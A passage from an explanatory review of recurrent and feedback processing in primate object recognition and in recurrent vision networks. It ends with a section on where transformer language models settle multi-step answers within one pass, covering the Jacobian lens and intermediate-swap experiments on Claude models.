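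The team then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. They trained a separate linear probe on each 10 ms of activity and, for each picture, noted when the probes identified the object as accurately as the monkeys did. The median time was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images.

IT neurons began to respond to both groups of pictures at the same time, to within a fifth of a millisecond, so a late start doesn't explain the delay. The delay was still about 24 ms when the researchers equalised contrast and other simple properties across the pictures. It was about 28 ms when the monkeys only watched, so it didn't depend on effort, and it also appeared in two animals with no training on the task. Slow neurons don't explain it either, because the delay was about 22 ms at the quickest quarter of the recording sites and about 18 ms at the slowest quarter.

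AlexNet's activations also stopped matching the brain at around the time the hard pictures were solved. They predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT activity from 90 to 110 ms, and less than 20% later on. (Networks with more layers and a small recurrent network did better on the late activity, as one would expect if later processing in IT resembles extra layers.)

These results make recurrence likely, but they show only when a probe can read the object's identity. A slower feedforward route into IT could in principle produce the same delay. The researchers also picked the 266 challenge images, a fifth of the total, because one feedforward network failed on them, so the fraction doesn't measure how often monkeys need feedback in ordinary life.

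In *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Needed* (2021), Kar and DiCarlo, from the same laboratory, therefore used a drug to silence parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe that exchanges signals with IT. They recorded from IT while monkeys identified objects. Without the prefrontal input, the code in IT got worse after about 150 ms, and the monkeys made more mistakes on the pictures that IT normally solves late. Both their behaviour and their IT activity became more similar to those of feedforward models.

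This is the strongest evidence in the section that later processing changes an answer, since the experimenters altered that processing and the answers changed. The drug impaired performance on late-solved pictures, which is hard to explain if it had simply made the monkeys drowsy or clumsy. The result doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex identifies the object. The drug acts for much longer than a single trial, so it removes both feedback about the current picture and any steady input that IT receives from the region. IT could be identifying the object itself and failing without that input, much as a language model fails if someone disables a layer that only passes the answer on.

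### What a mask interrupts

Researchers can rarely use drugs or electrodes in the human cortex, so most human studies use backward masking. A picture appears for, say, 20 ms before a meaningless pattern replaces it. The picture's signal travels up the ventral stream ahead of the pattern's. By the time higher areas send feedback about the picture to V1, V1 is responding to the pattern, so the feedback doesn't match its activity. On this account, which Wyatte and colleagues take from Lamme and Roelfsema, the mask leaves the first feedforward sweep intact but cuts off the recurrent activity that would follow. Masking would then be the closest equivalent in neuroscience to stopping an artificial network after one pass.

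DiCarlo's laboratory used this logic as a further check on its pictures. When a mask followed after 67 ms, accuracy was lower for challenge images than for control images by 0.81 in d′, a measure that allows for guessing (0 is chance, and 2 is about 84% correct for a viewer with no bias). When the mask came after 267 ms, the difference disappeared. Wyatte and colleagues describe a similar result from their own experiments, in which a mask after 100 ms impaired recognition of clear objects only a little but impaired recognition of heavily hidden or faint ones much more.

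Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, used masks to study how recurrence changes neural activity. They briefly showed people 24 pictures of everyday objects, each followed by a mask after a gap of either 17 ms or 600 ms. They recorded from 31 people with EEG, which times electrical activity precisely at the scalp, and from 27 people with fMRI, which locates activity precisely by tracking blood flow.

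Probes could distinguish the objects from about 70 ms in both conditions. The early mask began to lower their accuracy at 110 ms, and the loss was greatest at 230 ms. From 120 ms on, probes trained on trials with one gap and tested on trials with the other did much worse than probes trained and tested on the same gap, because the information was still there but in a different form. In the lateral occipital complex, a human region for object recognition, comparison with AlexNet suggested that recurrence had shifted the code from features of medium complexity towards more complex ones.

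The effect on people's answers was smaller. In the EEG sessions, they chose correctly between two options on 79% of early-mask trials and 88% of late-mask trials. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer on about 58% of early-mask trials and 75% of late-mask trials. So if the early mask stopped recurrence, the first wave was enough for most of the answers, even though later processing would have changed the code considerably.

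That "if" is disputed. An older explanation, from Breitmeyer and Ganz, places the interference in the feedforward signals themselves. Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, also found signs that very fast presentation cuts the first wave short. They showed 17 people streams of eleven pictures, at either 17 or 34 ms per picture, and asked whether each stream had included a face. The sixth picture was the target, and the five on either side masked it. People did well, with a d′ of 1.95 at the faster speed and 3.58 at the slower one.

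The team recorded with MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic field, and trained probes to tell individual pictures apart and to separate faces from objects.

| Presentation | Individual pictures: first readable | Individual pictures: peak | Face or object: peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture for 500 ms | 28 ms | 121 ms | 136 ms |
| Stream, 34 ms per picture | 64 ms | 100 ms | 169 ms |
| Stream, 17 ms per picture | 70 ms | 96 ms | 197 ms |

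As the stream got faster, the early peak came sooner and the category peak came later. A simple relay would have moved both peaks the same way or left both in place. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues conclude that the first wave ended early and that recurrent processing then took longer to make up for the weak start. In the slower stream, the early visual areas became active again at 169 ms, about when IT peaked (166 ms). The faster stream seemed to show the same pattern, but its second peak was not statistically significant.

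People who think a feedforward pass is sufficient have used the same kind of experiment as evidence, arguing that each new picture overwrites the last before any feedback can return. Viewers can spot a target at 13 ms per picture, according to *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*. But if early areas respond to the target again after four or five more pictures have appeared, the overwriting is incomplete. How well people do also depends on how well the pictures mask one another, so good performance doesn't prove that one pass was enough, and poor performance might mean that the mask disrupted the first pass.

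The mismatch with Xie and colleagues' results may be partly due to experimental design. Their viewers saw nothing directly before the target and saw the target for equally long in both conditions. The probes' accuracy didn't differ between conditions until 110 ms, so the mask probably spared most of the first wave. In the streams, viewers' brains were still processing earlier pictures when the target arrived.

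Even the renewed activity in early visual areas is uncertain. Carricarte and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-specific spatiotemporal dynamics of feedforward and feedback in human visual object perception*, found feedback in the lateral occipital complex but none in early visual cortex. A reviewer suggested this was because participants only had to watch for a colour change at the centre of the screen and could ignore the objects.

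### From a readable category to a decision

Ambiguous pictures prolong the later phase enough to make its steps visible. Gwilliams and King (2020), in *Recurrent processes support a cascade of hierarchical decisions*, showed 17 people characters that blended a letter with a digit, such as an E that shaded into a 6. Each person pressed one of two buttons to report a letter or a digit. The buttons swapped meanings between blocks of trials so that probes for the perceived category couldn't simply detect hand movements. People took 624 ms to respond to clear characters and 690 ms to highly ambiguous ones.

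Probes on whole-brain MEG recordings decoded the character's position best at 120 ms, which pair of shapes it came from at 225 ms, the category that the person reported at 370 ms, and the button press at 604 ms. The feedforward response had already passed through the visual areas by 150 to 200 ms.

Lateness alone doesn't establish recurrence, so Gwilliams and King also trained a probe at one moment and applied it at others. A probe for perceived category kept working for an average of 287 ms. A pure relay would have passed the information on to other neurons by then, so something was holding it in place, probably recurrent connections.

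The 370 ms figure needs some care because it marks the peak of a weak signal, with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the category could already be decoded at 150 ms. The early signal may reflect an initial leaning that later processing strengthens or overturns. The probe results don't distinguish these possibilities because they are averaged over trials and don't show how often an early leaning towards "letter" ended in a report of "digit".

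Researchers can more easily find when an animal commits to a decision if new evidence keeps arriving, because they can check when that evidence stops having an effect. Okazawa (2026) used this approach to study monkey neurons in TEa, an area in the ventral stream. The neurons kept something like a running average of the evidence for a category, and their sensitivity to new evidence dropped sharply once the animal had committed. Neurons in the parietal area LIP, which many researchers associate with such decisions, showed the same pattern at the same time or slightly later, so TEa probably didn't get its decision signal from LIP by feedback. If this result, which comes from a preprint, holds up, a visual area can take part in the decision as well as supply evidence for it.

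### A first sweep with its own dynamics

Most of the studies so far treat activity before about 100 or 150 ms as one feedforward pass. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*. They use recordings from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques as they viewed 1,000 photographs from 100 categories.

They predicted IT's activity at each moment from its own earlier activity, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added V4's earlier activity. V4 improved the prediction at two separate times, whereas a single wave should have produced only one improvement. V4's activity at 46 ms predicted IT at 74 ms, and its activity at around 80 ms predicted IT about 40 ms later. The two predictions used different patterns of V4 activity. The early one resembled the lower layers of a trained vision network, which respond to simple features, while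 the later one resembled the higher layers, which are closer to categories. *Response dynamics in macaque ventral stream recapitulate the visual hierarchy* reports a similar progression in IT, where individual neurons respond most strongly to different pictures early and late in their response.

Anthes and colleagues then asked how much of the category information in IT lies in the order of events. A linear probe on the best 10 ms of IT activity named the right category out of 100 on 23.5% of trials, and one on the average from 70 to 170 ms got 24.6%. A small recurrent network given twenty successive snapshots, from 50 to 240 ms, got 42.5%. The same network reached only 25.4% on the averaged activity, so its extra power as a probe doesn't explain the gain. Some of the gain may come from the longer time window. But accuracy fell to 30% when the researchers shuffled the order of the snapshots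 during training, so the order evidently mattered too.

This complicates any study that uses response timing to test for feedback. If V4 sends IT two different signals within 120 ms, an early response doesn't necessarily come from a single pass, and averaging over the first 100 ms of the response mixes the two signals. The 30 ms delay for challenge images could come partly from waiting for V4's later signal. That signal might itself depend on recurrence. Anthes and colleagues think recurrent connections probably drive these dynamics, but their evidence is correlational, and a feedforward circuit with fast and slow neurons could also send two signals. The success of their recurrent probe also doesn't show that the brain reads IT in the same way.

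The distinction between upward and downward signals still holds, because it is based on the direction of connections. Kar and DiCarlo's inactivation result doesn't depend on assuming that early activity is purely feedforward. But labelling activity as feedforward or recurrent by its timing alone becomes doubtful, and therefore so does the idea that IT settles on a fixed pattern at the end of the first wave, which the rest of the brain can then read.

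### When a percept becomes reportable

A person's brain can identify a picture that the person can't report seeing. When a word is masked strongly enough, people deny having seen it, but it still speeds up their response to a related word. Theories of consciousness disagree about which later stage of processing makes a stimulus reportable.

Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that a person becomes aware of an object when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, and that the first wave is unconscious however far it travels. Awareness could then begin at 100 to 150 ms, before the frontal lobes are much involved and possibly without the person being able to report it. Wyatte and colleagues describe a consistent result from Boehler and colleagues. When people correctly recognised a masked target, the signal from V1 changed between 100 and 120 ms, regardless of where they were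 directing their attention. But correct recognition isn't the same as awareness, so the result supports a role for early feedback more clearly than it supports Lamme's theory.

Global workspace theory, as Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed it for the brain, places awareness later. In this theory, many specialised circuits process an image at the same time without the person knowing. The content of one circuit may then reach a network of neurons with long connections, largely in the frontal and parietal lobes, which makes it available for speech, memory and planning. This event, called ignition, is a sudden spread of activity that then sustains itself, and it occurs roughly 250 to 300 ms after the image appears. A weaker stimulus produces a first wave of activity that dies away without ignition.

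Under the ignition account, the late brain response to a stimulus at the threshold of perception should be either strong or nearly absent on each trial. Suppose a sound is so faint that people hear it half the time, and the late response is scored as 10 for a loud sound and 0 for silence. If the response grew gradually with loudness, most trials with the faint sound would give values near 5. With ignition, half would give values near 10 and the rest values near 0. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at the spread across single trials to distinguish them.

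In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report*, Sergent and colleagues (2021) recorded EEG while people listened to faint speech sounds in noise, sometimes with the task of reporting what they heard and sometimes with no task. Early responses varied smoothly with the strength of the sound. Starting about 250 to 300 ms after the sound began, responses to the same sound at threshold split into two groups, with sustained activity on some trials and almost none on others. The late activity predicted what people reported. The split also appeared when people had no task, so deciding on a response didn't produce it.

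This is good evidence for an all-or-none event, but weaker evidence that the event is awareness. A defender of recurrent processing theory can accept the split and say that the person was already aware of the sound and that ignition only made it available for report. In the monkey results, a probe can identify a clearly visible object from IT activity by 115 or 145 ms, so ignition comes too late to be the step that identifies the object. Ignition may contribute more for stimuli at threshold, where at 200 ms the brain may still not have settled whether to treat the sound as present.

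The largest test of the workspace theory so far used stimuli that everyone could see. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, *Nature*, 2025) tested it against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts constrain one another and locates it mainly at the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions beforehand. The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity with fMRI, MEG or electrodes inside the skull.

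Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would hold the content and stay synchronised for as long as the picture stayed on. The consortium found lasting responses there that reflected how long the picture was visible, but did not find lasting synchrony. The lack of lasting synchrony counts against the theory's central claim, which ties experience to the connections between areas. It is also a problem for recurrent processing theory if awareness requires visual areas to keep exchanging signals.

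Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the content of experience and would ignite twice, when a picture appeared and when it vanished, because both events change what a person is aware of. Probes could read the category of a picture from frontal activity, and frontal and early visual areas synchronised in a way that depended on the content. But the consortium found little trace of some details that people plainly saw, such as which way a face was turned, and generally no ignition when the picture disappeared. Supporters can reply that viewers may have paid little attention to the end of a picture because its duration was irrelevant to the task, but they had agreed to the prediction in advance. The experiment doesn't undermine the threshold results, because every picture was easy to see. It tested what the brain does while a person goes on seeing something, whereas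 Sergent and colleagues tested what differs between hearing a sound and missing it.

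## Vision networks built with recurrent and feedback connections

Researchers can run tests on an artificial vision network that they can only approximate in a living brain. They can also train a second network without the recurrent or feedback connections and compare the two. These networks are far simpler than a monkey's visual cortex, so they are better evidence of what such connections can do than of what they do in the brain.

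### One network from step to step

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as a vertical edge, wherever it occurs, and later layers apply further filters to the results. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, built a recurrent version with seven layers. Each layer combines the signal from the layer below with its own output from the previous step:

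H(t, n) = φ(W(n) ∗ H(t, n−1) + L(n) ∗ H(t−1, n) + b(n))

H(t, n) is the activity of layer n at step t. W(n) holds the filters for the signal from below, L(n) holds those for the lateral signal, and b(n) is an offset. The asterisk stands for sliding a filter across its input, and φ rescales the sum and sets negative values to zero. The network has no feedback connections, so all its recurrence is lateral.

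The network runs for eight steps. Step 1 is an ordinary feedforward pass, after which the output layer gives the first readout, a probability for each category. At step 2 the network receives the same image again, but each layer now adds in what it computed at step 1, and the readout may change.

Spoerer and colleagues take the network's answer from the average of all readouts so far. If the first readout gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, and the second gives "cat" 0.2 and "dog" 0.7, the average favours "dog" by 0.55 to 0.35, so the answer changes from "cat" to "dog". They use the average because the latest readout alone became somewhat less accurate in the last few steps. They suspect this is a side effect of training, which rewarded accuracy at every step and so favoured getting the answer right early.

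### What the later steps add

Lateral connections add weights, and extra weights alone could improve accuracy, so the team also trained larger feedforward networks. The training photographs came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and ecoset, which has 565 categories chosen to be closer to everyday experience.

| Network | Weights | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
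| Feedforward, basic | 11.0 million | 58.42% | 64.25% |
| Feedforward, larger filters | 39.8 million | 56.46% | 62.81% |
| Feedforward, more filters | 40.0 million | 60.34% | 66.54% |
| Feedforward, more layers | 28.9 million | 62.68% | 68.36% |
| Recurrent, eight steps | 28.9 million | 64.37% | 69.98% |

The recurrent network was the most accurate, but it beat the deeper feedforward network by less than two percentage points and used more computation. After its first pass, it was right on 57.71% of ImageNet images. The later steps corrected a wrong answer on at least 6.7% of images, and possibly more, because they could also have made some right answers wrong.

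To find out which images need the later steps, Spoerer and colleagues let the network stop when it was confident. They measured its uncertainty by the entropy of the readout,

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each category. Entropy is zero when one category has all the probability, and highest when every category is equally likely. At one threshold that the team illustrates, the network stopped quickly on about half of the images and was highly accurate on them. It ran longer on the others and made more mistakes.

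The first pass is therefore enough mainly for images where one category already has most of the probability, though the network's answer was not necessarily final for all of them.

Stopping early also saves computation. When the team set the stopping threshold so that the recurrent network used as much computation on average as a given feedforward network, the two were about equally accurate. But when the recurrent network ran for the same number of steps on every image, it was somewhat less accurate than the deeper feedforward network that used a similar amount of computation. The recurrent network was efficient because it used less computation on easy images.

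### Predicting how long people take

If a network's later steps resemble recurrent processing in the brain, the images that take the network longest should also take people longest. Spoerer and colleagues asked 20 people to classify 96 photographs as animate or inanimate as quickly as possible. They added an output for the same classification at eight points in each network and recorded the first point where that output's uncertainty fell below a threshold. To keep the test fair, they set the threshold using other people's responses to other images.

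The recurrent network trained on ecoset predicted people's reaction times better than any of the feedforward networks, though not as well as other people's reaction times did. One of the feedforward networks was an unrolled version of the recurrent network, with separate weights for each step and 212.7 million weights in total. It classified photographs more accurately than the recurrent network but predicted reaction times less well. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that reusing the same connections may be important for explaining human reaction times.

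However, some of the recurrent network's advantage could come from the two-way output added to it rather than from its own loop. That output carried over part of its previous value at each step, while the feedforward networks had eight separate outputs.

### Activity that keeps changing after the answer settles

Thorat, Doerig and Kietzmann (2023), in *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition*, tested whether a network keeps processing an image after its answer has stopped changing. Their networks, some with lateral connections and some with feedback connections, ran for ten steps and learned to sort small photographs into 100 categories. For each image, the team found the step from which the label stayed correct, then measured how much the last vector before the output layer changed at each step.

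The vector moved equally far whether the label was already right or still wrong. All vectors moved less at later steps, even in untrained networks, so the slowdown comes from the architecture and doesn't show that a network has recognised anything.

Equal movements can have different effects because of the geometry of the output layer. This layer has a vector of weights for each category and chooses the category whose weights have the highest dot product with the network's vector. All the vectors that lead to one label form a cone with its tip at zero, and the label changes only when a vector crosses the edge of its cone. A vector of length 10 at an angle of 30° to the nearest edge lies 5 units from that edge, so a movement of 3 units can't change the label. A vector of length 4 at the same angle lies only 2 units away, so the same movement could change the label.

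Thorat and colleagues found that the vectors of misclassified images in their networks were shorter and less closely aligned with the weights of the chosen category, so they lay nearer to a boundary between categories. These vectors also leaned towards their own correct category more than towards the correct categories of other images given the same wrong label. Even in purely feedforward networks, the length of an image's vector predicted how soon the recurrent network would settle on the right answer. The first pass therefore seems to influence which answers later steps can correct.

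For images whose label has settled, later steps keep changing the network's activations but not its answer. Someone who recorded the activations without the output could easily think the answer was still changing. The same caution applies to brain recordings, where changing activity might accompany a decision that is already final.

The team analysed only images that ended with a stable, correct label, so the study doesn't show that later steps always preserve a correct answer. The drop in Spoerer and colleagues' late readouts shows that some correct answers are lost in later steps.

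### The same wiring can do different jobs

Researchers often suggest that feedback helps with degraded images by restoring what the noise has hidden. Lindsay, Mrsic-Flogel and Sahani (2022), in *Bio-inspired neural networks implement different recurrent visual processing strategies*, compared several ways in which a loop could do this. They trained a four-layer feedforward network on clean handwritten digits and froze its weights, so that its first pass already worked on clean images. They then added one of four kinds of recurrent connection to the first layer and ran the network for three steps:

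- predictive feedback from the second layer, trained to reconstruct the first layer's response to clean digits
- task-trained feedback from the second layer, trained to help the network classify degraded digits
- task-trained lateral connections within the first layer, trained for the same purpose
- fixed lateral connections that imitate surround suppression, in which neurons dampen the activity of others around them

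All four improved accuracy on degraded digits, while random connections did not. The team then compared the network's activity on each degraded digit with its first-pass activity on the clean version. Predictive feedback made the two more alike in the first layer, and this improvement carried through to the later layers. Task-trained feedback mostly made them less alike in the first layer, but it made them more alike in the last layer.

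This is possible because the frozen layers between the first and last can turn the first layer's activity into the right answer even if that activity doesn't form a clean picture. Task-trained feedback spread the first layer's responses into patterns it would not normally produce, which the later layers could separate more easily.

The two kinds of feedback connected the same layers, so a wiring diagram would not have shown the difference between them. Task-trained feedback had more in common with the task-trained lateral connections than with predictive feedback. Task-trained feedback and lateral connections led to similar mistakes, changed the first layer in similar ways, and helped with all four kinds of image damage (pixel noise, blur, low contrast and hidden parts). Predictive feedback helped significantly only with pixel noise and blur.

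The results also make it harder to tell from recordings where a loop is. Earlier researchers saw activity in late visual areas become more like the response to a clean image, and took this as evidence that recurrence in those areas was important. In Lindsay and colleagues' networks, the same change appeared in late layers even though the only loop was at the first layer or between the first two.

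The team looked for signs of either strategy in fMRI recordings of five people who had seen blurred and clear pictures. Predictive feedback fitted one person's data reasonably well, and no one's data strongly supported the task-trained strategy. This is weak evidence about the brain, especially because fMRI is too slow to track the individual steps of recurrent processing.

### Following a curve

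A deeper feedforward network might recognise a noisy digit without recurrence, but other visual problems need more sequential steps as the image gets larger. *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated-recurrent units* (2018) introduced one such problem, called Pathfinder, in which the network has to decide whether a path connects two white circles in an image containing several winding paths.

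A shallow feedforward network struggles with this because each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. If filters are three pixels wide, information spreads by one pixel per layer in each direction. A unit halfway between two circles 60 pixels apart therefore receives nothing from either circle until layer 30. Engineers can extend the reach by shrinking the image between layers, but this risks merging paths that run close together. The network also can't memorise the possible paths, because their number grows exponentially with length, as *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning* points out.

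A recurrent network can solve the problem by repeating one local rule. It starts by tagging the first circle. At each step, a point on a path receives the tag if one of its neighbours has it, and tagged points keep theirs. The tag therefore spreads along the path one point at a time and can't cross the gap to another path. If it reaches the second circle, the answer is yes. A path of 40 points needs 39 steps, but every step uses the same few weights.

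In brains and trained networks, the tag consists of raised activity. *Reinforcement Learning of Linking and Tracing Contours in Recurrent Neural Networks* calls the process incremental grouping and explains that it needs no neuron tuned to the curve's overall shape. In monkeys, raised activity spreads along the curve in V1 after the feedforward response, according to *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory*. People also seem to trace curves gradually. *Cognitive programs* describes an experiment by Jolicoeur and colleagues in which people judged whether two crosses lay on the same curve. They took longer to respond when the crosses were farther apart along the curve, corresponding to a tracing speed of about 40° of visual angle per second. At that speed, lengthening the route from 2.2° to 8.8° would add about 165 ms.

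*Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping* (2019) reports that a shallow network with lateral connections learned Pathfinder, while feedforward networks with orders of magnitude more weights struggled. The original Pathfinder study ran its recurrent network for eight, six or four steps and found that performance depended on the number of steps. In *How the visual brain can learn to parse images*, a recurrent network learned a tracing strategy by trial and error and reproduced how people's reaction times vary with a curve's curvature and its distance from other curves.

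A feedforward network could solve the problem in fewer layers, but it would need an enormous number of units. It could record whether each pair of pixels is connected, then join connections end to end, doubling the distance covered with each round. Six rounds would cover a path of 64 steps, but an image of 100 by 100 pixels has nearly 50 million pairs to record.

Spreading a tag doesn't work for every kind of grouping. *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping* also describes a version of the task in which the two circles lie on cluttered letters. A tag that follows any connected line could spread from one letter to the other, and the network would then group both as one object. Feedback from later layers might prevent this by supplying knowledge of letter shapes.

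### Changing the feedback itself

Feedback can also bring in information from another sense. Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, built networks with four visual and three auditory areas and gave them pictures of digits together with spoken digits. Each area combines its input from below with its own earlier activity, and feedback acts on the result like a volume control, multiplying it by

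m = 1 + max(0, W·h + b)

where h is the activity of the area that sends the feedback, and training sets W and b. With m = 1.5, a signal of 0.4 becomes 0.6, and a signal of 0 stays at 0. Feedback of this kind can strengthen a response, but it can't start one.

One network followed an estimate of human anatomy, in which visual areas send feedforward signals to auditory areas and receive feedback from them. In picture tasks it gave its answer from the highest visual area, so a sound could affect the answer only through feedback. Some pictures looked equally like two digits, so a network that ignored the sound could get only about half of them right. The brain-based network learned to use the sound information it received through feedback to choose between the two digits.

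The team also trained networks in which the connections between sight and hearing ran in the opposite direction, or in which all connection directions were random. When an ambiguous picture came with a sound that didn't match it, the brain-based network favoured the picture from the start of training, while the others had to learn to do so. People also tend to favour vision. All the networks learned equally well from clear pictures without sound, so the brain-based network wasn't simply better at vision.

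Another control network had no feedback between areas but kept the loops within each area. It was about as accurate as a brain-based network whose feedback could also weakly drive activity, but whether it relied more on sight or sound varied with the task and its random starting weights. Feedback therefore affected which solution the network learned more than how accurate it became.

The researchers changed the wiring before training, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if they removed feedback from a trained network. In the journal's assessment, the evidence for Tugsbayar and colleagues' central claim is solid, but there is only partial support for a general framework that predicts behaviour.

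In *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, Aquino, Kim and Rungratsameetaweemana (2026) altered networks that had already been trained. Each network received two signals in succession, each either +1 or −1, rather than images. A cue indicated which of two rules applied: answer +1 if the signals matched and −1 if they didn't, or the reverse. Of the 1,000 units in each network, 80% excited other units and 20% inhibited them. When one inhibitory unit suppresses another, it releases the excitatory units that the second one was inhibiting, which gives the network a way to switch between rules.

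In one network, the researchers halved the strength of the inhibitory connections onto inhibitory units that preferred the cue for the reversed rule. The network then tended to follow the ordinary rule whichever cue it received, so the damage had not simply disabled it. Weakening connections between inhibitory units seriously impaired all 20 networks that the team trained. Weakening connections from inhibitory to excitatory units also caused errors, so the ability to switch rules depends on more than one type of connection.

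The team then separated each network into a sensory part, which received the signals, and a higher part, which received the cue. A probe could read the current rule from the sensory part, so feedback must have carried it there. Halving the inhibitory-to-inhibitory connections within the higher part severely impaired performance, but halving the inhibitory feedback to the sensory part had little effect. The loops inside the higher part therefore mattered much more than this feedback, although excitatory feedback may have contributed more than inhibitory feedback did.

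Aquino and colleagues also analysed recordings from the visual cortex of mice. When experimenters silenced a type of cell that inhibits other inhibitory cells, probes became worse at telling from the recordings whether a patch of the image belonged to a figure or its background. This agrees with the model, but it does not show that the mice's decisions changed.

### When a network needs its loop

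Later steps have more room to help on difficult images, but on a still image they help only if they compute something that the first pass did not. *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* reports that recurrent networks trained on images with unchanging noise did no better at later steps. The paper attributes this to the networks' lack of internal noise, which means that averaging over repeated passes on the same image gains nothing. Lindsay and colleagues' digits also stayed the same between steps, but their loops helped because each step transformed the first layer's activity.

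Extra layers can replace recurrence if the number of steps is limited, as they did in Spoerer and colleagues' unrolled network. But a network that traces a curve by passing a tag along it one point at a time will fail beyond some length if it has a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network can trace longer curves by running for more steps, provided that the rule it has learned still works on them.

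How much a network computes in its first pass depends on how it was trained. Spoerer and colleagues rewarded correct answers at every step, and the first pass came within a percentage point of the basic feedforward network's accuracy. Lindsay and colleagues scored only the last step when they trained connections added to a frozen feedforward network, but that network could already classify clean digits. When they trained whole networks with recurrence from the start, on both clean and noisy digits, the networks needed several steps to reach their best accuracy even on clean digits. A feedforward pass can classify clean digits well, so these networks relied on later steps because of how they had learned the task.

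## Where a language model settles an answer within one pass

When a language model answers a question without writing out its reasoning first, it computes the first word of its answer in a single pass. The recurrent vision networks in the last section could run for more steps on a hard image, but a standard transformer uses the same number of layers in each pass, however hard the question is.

Two-step questions are a good way to study how a model uses these layers. To name the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the model has to identify Italy and then recall the euro. "Italy" appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers can find the layer where the model first represents Italy, and the layer after which changing that representation no longer affects the answer, they can narrow down where the decisive computation takes place.

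### When the first step comes too late

The step from Italy to the euro can use only the layers above the one where "Italy" becomes available. Suppose a 60-layer model computes "Italy" by layer 20, at the word "boot". Attention can copy it to the last word of the question in layer 21, which leaves 39 layers for finding the currency. Now suppose "Italy" doesn't appear until layer 45, and the weights that map countries to currencies are in layers 20 to 35. The model has both facts stored in its weights but can't combine them, because "Italy" appears after the layers that could find its currency.

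Biran and colleagues tested this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) with the repair experiment described earlier. They fed late activations back into an earlier layer, which corrected up to 66% of the failures. The activations came from the model's own run on the question, so this gave the model more layers to work with but no new facts.

This is good evidence that many of the answers failed for lack of depth, but the intermediate result may not have come too late in every case. Going through the middle layers again might also strengthen a result that was on time but weak. At least a third of the failures remained. In those cases the model may not have known one of the facts, or the early layers may have been unable to use an activation in the form that late layers produce.

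### The words a model is ready to say

To see an intermediate result appear, researchers need a readout that shows more than the final answer. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used the Jacobian lens for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for anything the model could report if asked, whether or not it was about to say it.

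For each layer, the lens gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation vector, so sums of these directions could reproduce any activation. The team therefore defined J-space as the set of vectors built from only a few lens directions, usually no more than 25, without negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the vector in this set nearest to it. These components account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

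The J-space has readable content only in a band of middle layers, from about 38 to about 92 on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. Below 38, the lens returns mostly noise. Within the band, a few words stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary, and the same word often stays at the top over several neighbouring tokens. Above 92, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token. For example, the team asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" across a range of layers. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

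The team acknowledges that both edges of the band are uncertain. The early layers may hold content that the lens can't read. The team placed the upper edge by looking at the statistics and has no principled test for telling an intermediate result from preparation to output a word.

### From the intermediate to the answer

An arithmetic problem shows the order most clearly. The team gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires 21, then 42, then 49. None of the three numbers appeared in the first third of the layers. They then rose together in the lens's ranking until about layer 71, when 21 reached the top. 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the numbers affected the output at about these depths. The model therefore did not settle the answer until near the end of the pass. But 49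 had begun to rise before 21 reached the top, so a number's first appearance in the ranking is a poor guide to when the model computes it.

To find out whether the model uses a readable intermediate, the team swapped it for another. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the lens finds "spider" in the middle layers. Let v₁ be the lens direction for "spider" and v₂ the one for "ant". The swap measures how much of each direction the activation h contains, c₁ and c₂, and exchanges the two amounts:

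h ← h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

If c₁ is 3 and c₂ is 0.5, this removes 2.5 units of "spider", adds 2.5 units of "ant" and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. A model that had just memorised "8" as the ending of this sentence should not have answered 6.

In a test of 50 two-step questions, each intermediate was replaced with another chosen at random from the same category. The model's top choice became the answer that follows from the new intermediate 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

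The "spider" direction might already contain some "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly, without a second step. To check this, the team also swapped the answers themselves and applied each kind of swap over different ranges of layers, much as in the earlier test for locating an addition. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier in the model's depth than swapping the answer. This puts the second step between the two depths, though only as a median over the questions on which the swap worked.

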